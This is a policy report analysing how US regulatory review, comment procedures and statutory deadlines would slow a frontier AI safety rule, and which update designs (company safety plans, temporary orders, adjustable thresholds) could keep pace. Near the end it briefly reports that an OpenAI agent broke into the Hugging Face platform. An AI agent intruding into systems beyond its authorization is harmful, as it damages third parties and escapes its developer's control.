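The rate at which the agency discounts future harm matters too. OMB revised Circular A-4, its guidance on writing assessments, in 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that the revision set a default discount rate of 2% a year and recommended counting effects worldwide. Executive Order 14192 restored the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7% and concentrates on effects on Americans. The present value of a $1 trillion disaster 30 years away is about $550 billion at 2% and $130 billion at 7%. If the disaster is three years away, the figures are $940 billion and $820 billion, so the rate matters little to anyone who expects the danger soon. The focus on Americans could matter more. If a quarter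 of the loss fell on the United States, counting only that share would raise the break-even cut in risk from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,250.

Daniel Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, doubts that the method works well in the hardest cases. An agency uses the method because it cannot estimate the risk, but it may be no better at setting upper and lower limits on that risk. Farber points out that officials had not planned for hijackers using airliners as weapons or for a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Years of approving similar projects without an accident can also persuade an agency that the risk is negligible.

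Farber also warns against asking only whether the benefit is more likely than not to exceed the cost. Suppose an agency thinks the AI rule has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by only 1 in 20,000 and a 10% chance of cutting it by 1 in 500. The rule would probably fall short of break-even. But the average cut is about 1 in 4,100, which is enough to break even, and the unlikely case accounts for most of that average.

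Break-even analysis can also justify rules that do hardly any good, because almost any rule passes if officials may assume a loss of $10 trillion or more. The method is therefore more useful for comparing AI safety rules than for deciding whether to have one. If independent testing and incident reporting guard against the same disaster, the agency can ask which prevents more of the loss per dollar without knowing how large the loss would be.

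### What review adds

An outside reviewer can catch mistakes in an impact assessment, as California's finance department did with the privacy agency's figures. Knowledge of AI risk is also spread across the departments that would read a draft. Sunstein's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* describes OIRA as mainly an "information aggregator" that gets this kind of knowledge to the agency writing the rule. Graham and Noe name AI among the subjects that will still need several agencies to work together, and add that OIRA's career staff, unlike most White House staff, stay on when the president changes.

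These writers all held senior jobs at OIRA, and Graham and Noe acknowledge that they may be biased. Review has also failed to stop serious errors. In the first Trump administration, the assessment for weaker car emissions standards predicted that lower car prices would reduce the number of cars on the road. Revesz and Livermore compared this to believing that the earth is flat. The administration wanted the rule, and OIRA let the proposal through.

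Statistical evidence on whether more analysis produces better rules is limited. Moffa (2020), in *Word Limited*, found that longer EPA rules had higher estimated net benefits. That fits the idea that extra work improves rules, but the estimates are EPA's own, and the agency probably writes more about the rules that matter most. Moffa did not confirm that longer rules do better in court, which is some evidence against the claim that thorough analysis protects a rule in court. However, length is a crude measure of thoroughness, and agencies may write most when they expect to be sued.

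More text does not seem to add delay, either. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong studied 150 EPA rules from 1986 to 1989 and found that a rule's length did not predict the time from proposal to final rule. Attention from senior officials did shorten that time. But like the Interior study, theirs measured time only from the proposal.

The longer a rule stays useful, the less review has to improve it to be worth the wait. As a rough example, suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and prevents an average of $1 billion in annual losses, for a net benefit of $800 million a year. Delaying it 90 days for review then costs the public about $200 million. To make up for that, review has to raise the rule's net benefit by 2.5% if the rule stays useful for ten years, or by about 12% if it is out of date after two. Review is therefore easier to justify for a lasting duty, such as reporting serious incidents,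 than for a list of tests that will soon be obsolete.

### When waiting pays

Waiting can be worthwhile when knowledge is growing fast, as it is in AI, because an agency that regulates too early may make companies pay for safeguards that turn out to be useless. Suppose a rule would cost $200 million a year, and the agency thinks it has a one in ten chance of preventing $1 billion of losses a year and otherwise would prevent nothing. The expected benefit is $100 million a year, half the cost. If research would settle the question within a year, the agency should wait and adopt the rule only if the danger proves real.

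If the chance is three in ten, the average benefit is $300 million, so waiting a year loses $100 million on average, even though the agency learns just as much. This assumes the agency could drop a useless rule after a year. If companies also had to spend an unrecoverable $200 million upfront, waiting would again be slightly better.

Companies cannot recover money spent on unnecessary tests, which is a reason to delay a rule. But a government also cannot undo a pandemic started with the help of AI, and the risk of such irreversible harm is a reason to act. The possible harm from frontier AI is far larger than the cost to companies, but its likelihood is disputed.

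If an agency waits a year for better evidence and then starts a rulemaking that takes 30 months, the public is unprotected for three and a half years. Drafting a rule costs far less than complying with it. McGarity's estimate of more than $2 million for an impact assessment, though decades old, is about 1% of what the rule in the example would cost in a single year. So an agency can start work while the danger is still uncertain and decide at the end whether to issue the rule.

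Rules that produce information, such as reporting requirements, are a special case, because an agency that postpones them until it knows more about a risk also postpones one of its main ways of learning about it.

### Informing a rule or vetoing it

An impact assessment can either inform officials, who still make the decision, or be a test that the rule must pass. California's finance department could only comment on the privacy agency's figures, while the EU's scrutiny board could delay the AI Act until staff rewrote their assessment.

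The long delays that critics fear come mainly from the power to veto a rule. If someone can reject a rule because of its assessment, the agency cannot tell how much analysis is enough, so it has reason to keep adding more. An advisory assessment can have a fixed deadline, when the agency publishes what it knows and notes the gaps.

Even then, cost-benefit analysis seldom holds up a draft at OIRA. Sunstein writes that costs and benefits are not usually the main issue in a review, and that long reviews usually mean other departments have concerns that the agency has not yet resolved. EPA's list of chemicals of concern stayed at OIRA far longer than it takes to check an assessment. If the government abolished impact assessments but let OIRA go on holding drafts, most delays of that kind would remain. The ten-for-one requirement can also block a rule, and because it ignores benefits, a better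 assessment of the danger would not help the rule pass.

American courts can treat an assessment meant to inform a decision as grounds for overturning it. If judges increasingly strike down rules because the benefits do not seem to justify the costs, an agency has to write every assessment as though a court could use it to strike down the rule. Congress could largely prevent this for AI by specifying what the rule must contain and stating that the assessment is for information only. Graham and Noe accept that an agency's duty to weigh costs gives way where a statute forbids weighing them. If the statute also set a deadline, the agency could issue the rule before it had found ten rules to repeal.

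## Can centralized review be made faster, or lawfully skipped?

The president can issue a memorandum that shortens centralized review or drops it for a whole class of rules. Skipping public comment would save more time on an AI safety rule, perhaps a year, but an agency that does so may lose in court. Congress can set a deadline, and can provide that a draft becomes law if the agency misses it. So far the White House has offered its fastest route only to agencies that want to remove rules.

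### Shorter limits for repeals

In October 2025 Clark sent agencies OIRA memorandum M-25-36, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*. It cut the 90-day review limit to 28 days for drafts that remove regulation on factual grounds, and to 14 days for repeals of rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful", meaning that their text plainly conflicts with higher law. Drafts that add regulation kept the 90-day limit.

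Clark gave ossification as the reason, relying partly on Pierce's thinly supported claim about economically significant rules. His point that procedure also slows repeal was better supported. He cited an example from the law professor Aaron Nielson, in which officials in Trump's first term suspended a methane rule while they worked on changing it, and a court put the rule into effect anyway.

OIRA may exceed the new time limits for drafts that are technically complex, that deregulate an entire sector or that are likely to bring major lawsuits. An AI safety rule would probably be both complex and heavily litigated, so its review might take more than 28 days even if the memorandum covered new rules.

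Early results are modest. Two months later, Dudley found reviews "slightly shorter" but thought it too soon to see a trend (*DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started*, The Regulatory Review, 2025). Ballotpedia reported 111 drafts waiting at OIRA in early January 2026 and 98 in early February, about the same as a year before. Reviews of most drafts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent in 2026 took longer than 28 days.

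The SEC's plan to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly was the kind of rule the president wanted. It reached OIRA on 27 March, according to Cooley's *An OIRA Review Means That a SEC Rulemaking is Coming Soon*, and cleared in the last week of April, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal Clears White House Review* (2026). The review took 31 to 34 days, which is quick for OIRA but still over the new limit. Goodwin's *SEC Submits Several Rulemakings for Review* (2026) adds that OIRA has typically reviewed most SEC proposals in far less than 90 days.

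OIRA may not have been the main obstacle to repeals. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reported that agencies were already missing the dates in the president's first regulatory agenda, and Clark complained in the memorandum that they lacked energy.

If OIRA did keep to 28 days for an AI safety rule, the time saved would be worthwhile. Reviews of rules below the "economically significant" class averaged 89 days in 2025, so cutting two reviews to 28 days each would save about 122 days, a little less than METR's recent doubling time of 131 days.

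Dudley expects shorter reviews to weaken the analysis and the coordination between departments. They could also save less time than they appear to, because the memorandum encourages "early and substantive discussions" with OIRA, which official review times don't include.

### The Treasury's tax rules

The first Trump administration tried short review limits in one field, tax, where they applied to rules that added burdens as well as those that removed them. Some tax regulations had long been exempt from centralized review. Trump ordered the Treasury and OMB to reconsider the exemption, and the two signed an agreement on 11 April 2018 (text in Tax Notes' *Treasury, OMB Come to Agreement on Tax Reg Review*, 2018). OIRA would review significant tax rules, generally within 45 days, or within ten working days if urgent. Within a year the rules would also need cost-benefit analyses, according to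 the Congressional Research Service's *OMB and Treasury Agree on Process for Issuing New Tax Rules* (2018).

The Biden administration ended the arrangement on 9 June 2023 and took tax rules out of OIRA review, as Baker McKenzie's *OIRA and Treasury finally end 40-year "it's complicated" relationship* (2023) describes. The accounting firm Deloitte forecast in *OMB removed from tax regulatory review loop* (2023) that the change could speed up tax guidance. A comparison of tax rules before and after would be hard to interpret because the 2018 agreement came just after a major tax law, when the Treasury was writing an unusual number of rules in a hurry.

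Without asking Congress, the Treasury and OMB introduced review with a time limit half the usual length, and later abolished that review. A president could similarly set a 45-day or ten-day limit on reviewing AI safety rules, and the next president could cancel it.

The 1993 review order also allows two exceptions, both of which depend on the White House wanting the rule. OIRA's head may waive review of a significant rule. In an emergency, or when the law requires faster action than review allows, an agency need only notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the usual steps as far as practicable.

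### Deadlines set by Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that an agency only has to act "within a reasonable time" unless Congress says otherwise. Congress can set either a non-binding target or a hard deadline. Sylvester (2024) reports that agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those Congress set in that period.

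An agency faces few consequences for missing a deadline. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) point out that someone has to sue, and that a court can then do hardly anything except set another deadline. They found that deadlines make agencies act sooner but called the effects "modest". They also linked deadlines to interim final rules, so some of the time saved may come from postponing public comment until after a rule takes effect.

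The political scientists Stéphane Lavertu and Susan Webb Yackee found that deadlines can be associated with more delay, according to the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank. This does not necessarily contradict Gersen and O'Connell, because Congress is likely to set deadlines for rules it expects agencies to put off. Rules with deadlines could therefore be slow on average even if every deadline sped up its rule a little.

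Agencies also have limited staff and face political constraints. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat missed deadlines as the result of managers fitting many required rules within these limits. An AI deadline would help more if Congress also paid for staff able to write the rule.

*A Race for the Regs* argues that deadlines should work best when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because the coalition that passed the law can press the agency before the next election. A deadline the new Congress wrote in 2027 would lack that advantage. But many of the quick rules under the 2010 banking and health insurance laws appeared after Democrats had lost the House, so support from the president may matter more.

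A deadline can also cut centralized review short. OIRA's log has a separate label for reviews that ended because of a statutory or court deadline, presumably because the agency had to publish before OIRA finished. Ballotpedia's tables show 28 of these among the 554 reviews that ended in 2024.

### Hammer clauses

A hammer clause sets an automatic consequence for an agency that misses its deadline. Usually, the agency's proposal becomes the final rule on the due date.

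Congress put such a clause in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which required new food labels. The health and agriculture departments disagreed about the labels, and President George H. W. Bush settled the dispute himself. The final rules came out in January 1993, 26 months after the law. One case cannot show how much time the clause saved, but the clause did prevent officials who disliked the proposal from stopping it by letting the argument drag on.

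Congress can also specify in a statute what happens if an agency misses a deadline. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, companies would lose the right to dispose of untreated waste on land if EPA failed to set treatment standards by certain dates. This gave the companies a reason to want EPA to finish on time.

A fallback written into the statute would probably suit AI better than a clause that turns proposed rules into final ones. Such a clause has no effect until the agency proposes a rule, which can take years. It could also put an outdated or badly drafted proposal into force without the corrections that comments would have brought. Congress could instead require developers to report serious incidents and to publish and follow a safety plan until the agency's own rule took effect. Those duties would stay useful for years, so a crude version of them would do less harm than a crude list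 of tests.

### Skipping public comment

Notice and comment usually takes at least a year, according to Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026). In the 30-month example, skipping that year would cut the capability multiple from about 125 to about 18, while skipping both White House reviews would cut it to 56.

An agency may lawfully skip public comment if it has good cause to find that it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It can then issue an interim final rule and take comments afterwards. OIRA still reviews the significant ones, so the agency goes through one review instead of two before the rule takes effect. Crews counts 41 interim final rules that OIRA reviewed in 2025. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, there were 77, three times as many as the year before.

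Judges do not always accept an agency's claim of good cause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* describes an interim rule that applied a sex-offender registration law retroactively. Federal courts split over whether the rule was legal and how closely to examine good-cause claims.

Several agencies that skipped comment have lost in court in 2026:

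- Five legal aid groups sued on 26 February over an interim final rule on immigration appeals. The court had struck down key parts by the end of March, according to the UK-US Immigration Law Review's *Court Vacates Key Provisions of EOIR Interim Final Rule* (2026).
- A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee for H-1B work visas, partly because the public had no chance to comment. Another federal court had upheld the fee, as The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) notes.
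- The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in August against Energy Department standards for cooking appliances. The Biden administration had issued them as a "direct final rule", without a proposal.

The immigration case shows how little time an agency may gain. An agency that skips comment to save a year and then loses in court within five weeks has to start again with a proposal, so it saves no time.

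Clark overstated a 2020 Supreme Court decision on health insurance when he told agencies that they had the Court's "full endorsement" to issue interim final rules. The Court upheld final rules that agencies had issued after taking comments on the interim versions. It did not decide whether those agencies had good cause to skip comment at the start. Taking comments late may therefore save a final rule, but a judge can still block the interim one.

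The claim of good cause would be strongest just after an unexpected discovery, such as an AI model that could break into power grids. It would be weak for a general testing rule, because an agency that had studied frontier models for two years would struggle to explain why it had no time for consultation.

Congress could strengthen the good-cause claim by setting a very short deadline. Clark cites two appeals court decisions, from 1979 and 1982, that accepted a statutory deadline as good cause, although another appeals court rejected that argument in a parallel 1979 case. A statute that expressly allowed an interim final rule would be safer.

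### Repeals without comment

Clark's memorandum applies the good-cause exception to repeals in a new way. He reasons that if a rule is illegal, no comment can make it legal, so comment is "unnecessary". He adds that because the agency is not allowed to enforce such a rule, spending time and money on comment would be "contrary to the public interest".

The argument works for a rule that a court has already declared illegal, but Clark says such rules are only a small part of what he has in mind. He tells agencies to repeal a rule if they are convinced it is unlawful and their position has "a reasonably good chance of success". Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether many of those rules are unlawful, and public comments might show that the agency had misread the statute.

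Farber writes in *The Case Against Rollback Exceptionalism* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that most lawyers and economists think the same rules apply to regulation and deregulation. Dudley cites a 1983 Supreme Court decision that applies the same standard to repeals as to new rules. An agency that changes its mind about the facts may even have to explain itself in more detail than it did the first time, according to a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

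Katie Tracy of Public Citizen, which opposes the repeals, told Government Executive that agencies used to claim good cause rarely and now do so often, without justifying it. The three court decisions from 2026 don't test Clark's theory directly, because none concerned a rule repealed on the ground that it was illegal, but they suggest that some judges will be skeptical.

### Military and foreign affairs rules

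Rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function are exempt from notice and comment. Some appeals courts have accepted the foreign affairs exemption only where public comment would clearly cause trouble with other countries, so a rule does not qualify just because it affects foreigners.

Export controls have a firmer basis, because Congress exempted them from most ordinary rulemaking law and from the usual kind of court challenge. That helps explain how quickly Commerce eased its limits on chip sales to China.

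The exemption does not remove the requirement for centralized review, because the 1993 order covers exports of non-defense goods. In mid-2026, for example, OIRA listed a Commerce export rule on Sudan sanctions as pending. Commerce could send its June 2026 letter to Anthropic without review only because the letter was not a rule.

### What a frontier AI rule could use

| Device | Likely saving for an AI safety rule | Who has to act |
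|---|---|---|
| 28-day limit on each of two reviews | About four months | President or OIRA |
| Waiver of both reviews | About six months | OIRA |
| Interim final rule | About a year, if it survives in court | Agency with good cause, or Congress |
| Statutory deadline | Modest, on past evidence | Congress |
| Hammer clause | Nobody has measured it | Congress |

The savings in the first two rows assume reviews of 89 days, and a contested AI rule might take longer than that.

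None of these devices gives an agency new legal authority. An interim final rule requiring safety tests of every frontier model might survive a challenge over the lack of prior public comment and still fail because no statute authorizes it. Congress would therefore have to act before most of the faster routes could help with a general safety rule, and it could include a deadline, a fallback and permission to issue an interim final rule in the same law.

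### Easier to remove than to add

Under present policy, an agency that wants to add an AI safety rule faces two reviews of up to 90 days each, which can be extended, as well as a comment period and the search for ten rules to repeal. A later administration that considered the rule illegal could send a repeal to OIRA for a 14-day review and skip the comment period. The repeal could also take effect immediately, because the usual 30-day wait does not apply to a rule that only lifts a restriction.

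Officials do not always use the quick route. In December 2025, the health department issued an ordinary proposal to remove the AI provisions from its rule on medical software. Rules that rest on an old or vague statute are the most exposed to quick repeal, because the Supreme Court no longer defers to an agency's reading of one. Without a new law from Congress, an AI safety rule would probably rest on such a statute.

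Congress can also remove rules quickly. Under the Congressional Review Act, a simple majority in each house can overturn a recent rule if the president signs the measure. Republicans had used it against 22 Biden rules by April 2026, according to the American Action Forum's count in Government Executive. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law, so an AI rule overturned this way would be much harder to replace than one an agency had repealed.

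Dudley warns that a future president could use the good-cause shortcut the opposite way, to impose sweeping rules without comment, by arguing that delay was against the public interest. Supporters of AI regulation might welcome that, but the next administration could remove the rules just as quickly. Developers would then have little reason to spend money on complying, and might wait for the result of the next election.

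## Can rules keep up without passing through review each time?

US regulators of children's products, illegal drugs and medical devices can each already update a rule without sending it back through centralized review, within about six months and sometimes immediately. In each case Congress settled in advance how later changes would happen. An AI safety law could copy any of these designs, although the first version would take as long as any other new law or rule. The best design for frontier AI is probably a general duty on developers to write and follow their own safety plans. Its weakness is that governments have few people to check the plans.

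### Industry standards that become law automatically

Under a 2008 law, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) turns the industry's voluntary standards for products such as cribs and toddler beds into binding safety rules, sometimes making them stricter. The standards usually come from ASTM International, a private body whose committees write them.

When ASTM revises one of these standards, it notifies CPSC, which then has 90 days to reject the revision for not improving safety. Otherwise the revision becomes binding 180 days after the notice, unless CPSC sets a later date.

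The safety standard for toddler beds is a recent example (CPSC, 2026). ASTM sent notice of a revision on 2 March 2026, so the revision was due to become binding on 29 August. CPSC asked for comments and received six, all from individuals. In May it published a short rule to update the reference in the federal rulebook. OIRA decided that this rule was not significant, so it did not need centralized review. CPSC could have skipped the rule, because the 2008 law makes the new standard binding if the agency does nothing.

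At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, AI capability would grow about 2.6-fold in 180 days and about 125-fold in a 30-month rulemaking. But the 180 days don't include the time ASTM spends writing the revision, and updates are not especially frequent. CPSC updated its standard for infant swings in May 2024, and the next version was due to take effect in July 2026, according to *USA*, a notice from the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

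The procedure can also fail for trivial reasons. CPSC counts ten revisions of the toddler bed standard since it first became binding in 2011, and only three had become law before 2026. The agency voted twice to keep the older version, and a 2018 revision never became binding because ASTM did not notify CPSC of it.

The 2026 revision changed "gage" to "gauge" and clarified that a toddler bed is "intended", rather than "sized", to take a crib mattress. CPSC found that none of the changes affected safety, which would seem to be a reason to reject the revision, but allowed it anyway. Because the changes were minor, this case is weak evidence of how the procedure would handle a revision that companies opposed.

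### Emergency orders against new drugs

US law bans drugs largely by listing them, so chemists can evade a ban by slightly altering a banned molecule into one that isn't listed. Listing a drug permanently requires a formal rulemaking, with the opportunity for a hearing. Congress therefore lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) place a substance in Schedule I, the most restricted category, by temporary order.

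DEA must find that the order is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers three factors instead of the usual eight: the history of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. It must notify the health department and publish its intention, then wait at least 30 days. The order lasts two years, and DEA can extend it by up to a year if it has started work on a permanent listing. In December 2025 it extended the order for CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a drug it had first listed two years earlier (DEA 2025).

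Congress wrote that DEA may ban drugs temporarily "by order", so the agency treats these bans as orders, not rules. DEA says in *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2025) that they therefore need neither notice and comment nor OIRA review. That document banned seven nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids that first appeared on the US drug market in 2019. DEA wrote to the health department on 15 April 2025, published its intention on 26 June and issued the order on 15 October, 183 days after the letter and 111 days after publishing its intention. It acted faster on another drug, bromazolam, publishing its intention on 15 December 2025 with the temporary order taking effect 91 days later.

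Those figures leave out the time DEA spends gathering evidence before it starts. Officials told GAO that a temporary order for a single new variant of fentanyl typically took over a year, during which more variants appeared (*Synthetic Opioids*, 2021). A forensic laboratory reported on one of the seven nitazenes in November 2023, almost two years before the ban. By the time DEA acted, toxicologists had found five of the seven in at least 37 cases.

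The agency also had to keep listing nitazenes. It listed ten between August 2020 and July 2024, two more in August 2025 and then these seven, for a total of 19 in just over five years.

### Banning a whole class

In February 2018, DEA tried to get ahead of the chemists who were producing variants of fentanyl. Its temporary order covered any unlisted substance that differed from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways, rather than naming each substance. The class includes thousands of chemicals, many of which nobody has studied.

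DEA identified 26 new variants in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it. Laboratory reports of variants that DEA had not listed by name fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019.

The second comparison is much weaker than it looks. Shortly before the order, DEA listed 11 variants by name, which removed them from the later count. Adding their 5,065 reports back raises that count to 5,852, about 17% below the earlier one. China also banned fentanyl variants as a class in May 2019. GAO did not try to determine what caused the decline.

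The drug market also moved to other opioids. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, a study of deaths in the Australian state of Victoria, notes that the American and Chinese class bans have been associated with the emergence of synthetic opioids unrelated to fentanyl, including nitazenes. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* says the restrictions led to nitazenes. The timing fits that explanation, but suppliers might have found nitazenes anyway. Members of Congress have since proposed banning nitazenes as a class, in the *Nitazene Control Act* (2025) and the *Strengthening Tools to Outlaw Poisonous Nitazenes Act* (2026).

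The emergency power was a poor way to make a lasting rule. DEA could not gather enough evidence on thousands of chemicals to list the class permanently, so Congress had to extend the order several times. Congress made the ban permanent only in July 2025, more than seven years after the order (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, 2025).

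Critics say the definition covers some harmless substances and misses dangerous opioids with a different structure. A computing threshold for AI has the same problem, because it uses how a model was made as a stand-in for what the model can do. A 2019 bill would have defined banned opioids by their effect on the body instead. The AI equivalent, a definition based on dangerous abilities, would be harder to avoid but would depend on tests that soon become outdated.

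### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorize many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change to a device usually requires a new application. This is awkward for AI software because developers improve it by retraining it on new data. In December 2022 Congress added a section to the drug and device law that lets a company submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes listed in it without another application.

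A plan has to say what will change and how the company will train, test and release the new version. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner, and the company could release the updated version without waiting for FDA if it still passed a stated accuracy test.

The plan becomes part of the device's official description, so the company must follow it exactly. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change needs a new application if the plan does not list it or if the new version fails the plan's tests. Plans therefore do not help with changes nobody predicted. The system was also slow to set up, as FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices two years after Congress passed the law. It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations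 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

### Thresholds that officials can adjust

The EU and California both wrote their rules for frontier models around a fixed amount of computing and expected the number to become outdated.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations as technology develops. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it adopts by itself under powers in an existing law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An update could therefore take effect a little over three months after the Commission adopts it, which is less time than METR's measure takes to double.

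The Commission does not appear to have used the power. Experts and EU governments had urged it to update the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had to weigh adaptability against legal predictability.

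Adjusting the threshold is also complicated. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so the Commission would have to decide which matters more. Alternatively, the Act lets the Commission designate individual models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, so these reviews have not yet led to any changes.

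The department can only recommend changes, which legislators have to pass. An ordinary California bill takes effect the January after it passes, so a recommendation made at the start of 2027 would probably become law in January 2028. Capability would grow about sevenfold in that year if it kept doubling every 131 days.

### Safety plans that companies write

SB 53 also avoids the need for frequent updates by leaving most of the technical content to developers. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model above the threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must follow the plan, review it every year and publicly explain any important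 change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

SB 53 does not require an independent audit, and no official has to approve a company's plan or a change that weakens it. The state's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million each time it breaks its own plan, which is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

The EU gives officials more power to check compliance. Developers of the most advanced models must take measures against risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). Those that signed the code of practice's safety chapter do this through their own written safety frameworks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million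 (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million.

The EU unit that evaluates AI models had only 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A few days earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had already published a safety framework and signed the EU's code, so such commitments do not guarantee that a company can control its models.

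American drug law shows another weakness of broad duties. Since 1986, prosecutors have been able to treat an unlisted drug as illegal if its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a listed one. That standard never needs updating, but prosecutors told GAO that trials turn into a "battle of the experts" and that one jury may find a substance illegal when another does not. A court deciding whether a developer had adequately reduced a catastrophic risk would hear the same kind of dispute. It is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise in its plan, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

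### Objections to these designs

One objection is that voters cannot remove the people who write the updates, because ASTM is a private organization. Its binding standards are also less freely available than other laws. Anyone who wants more than a read-only copy on ASTM's website has to buy one or make an appointment at CPSC's office. CPSC can reject a revision, but only on one ground and within 90 days.

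Capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation, would be a greater danger for AI than for toddler beds. Few people outside the leading developers know how to test a frontier model, so those developers would probably dominate any standards committee. They could write tests that their own models already pass or that smaller rivals cannot afford. CPSC twice voted to keep an older standard, which shows that a regulator can resist revisions, but to do so it needs staff who understand them.

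The Constitution also limits how far Congress can delegate its powers. The Supreme Court upheld DEA's emergency power in 1991, partly because Congress had specified what the agency must find before acting. Delegation to private bodies is harder to defend, because courts expect a government agency to keep control. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps run, because the Federal Communications Commission still made the decisions. An AI law modeled on CPSC's, with the agency able to reject revisions, would probably pass that test. A law that gave legal force to whatever a group of AI companies agreed on, with no official able to refuse it, would probably fail.

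Standards bodies can also be slow, as they were with the EU's standards for high-risk AI. The effect of a delay depends on what applies in the meantime. If ASTM takes years to revise a standard, the old one stays in force. The EU had no earlier standard to use, so it postponed the duties for high-risk AI.

### Which designs suit frontier AI

The table ranks the designs by how well frontier AI meets the conditions each design needs. The growth figures assume capability doubles every 131 days and cover only the legal steps.

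| Rank | Design | Time per update | Growth in capability during the update | What frontier AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broad duty with company safety plans | Up to the company | Little or none | Enough outside checkers |
| 2 | Temporary orders | 91 to 183 days | 1.6-fold to 2.6-fold | Clear evidence before serious harm |
| 3 | Adjustable thresholds | Three months or more (EU), about a year (California) | 1.6-fold to sevenfold | A number that tracks danger closely |
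| 4 | Automatic adoption of standards | 180 days | 2.6-fold | Agreed tests and an established standards body |
| 5 | Changes approved in advance | None for listed changes | None | Predictable changes and a licensing system |

Broad duties come first because they work best in industries like frontier AI, where there are only a few companies, and those companies know more about their products than officials do and can afford to manage the risks. Governments can also fix the main weakness of broad duties by hiring more evaluators or requiring independent audits, without having to predict what the next model will do.

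Temporary orders would be useful when someone discovers a danger suddenly. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 worked like an emergency order, but without the limits that Congress put on DEA. Commerce gave no public notice, and the letter did not have to expire. A statute could require a published finding of danger and a fixed end date, while allowing less than 30 days' notice in an emergency. Such orders would be easier to enforce than a drug ban, because officials know who the leading developers are. But DEA usually waits for evidence that people are already taking a drug, and a similar wait could be disastrous with AI. An order also cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

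Adjustable thresholds are useful mainly for deciding which companies the other duties cover. They rank third because training computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and because the EU's experience suggests that officials may leave an outdated threshold in place even when they can change it quickly.

Automatic adoption could become more useful as the science of testing matures. For now, it would speed up the legal step, but agreeing on what to test takes longer. Developers would also have to follow a standard written partly by their competitors.

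Advance approval fits frontier AI worst. A company can describe in advance how it will retrain stroke software, but new frontier models often have abilities that their developers did not plan. Advance approval also requires a regulator that authorizes products before sale, and the June 2026 executive order ruled out mandatory licensing for AI models. If Congress created a licensing system, approved plans could cover small updates between major releases, such as a fix that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often.
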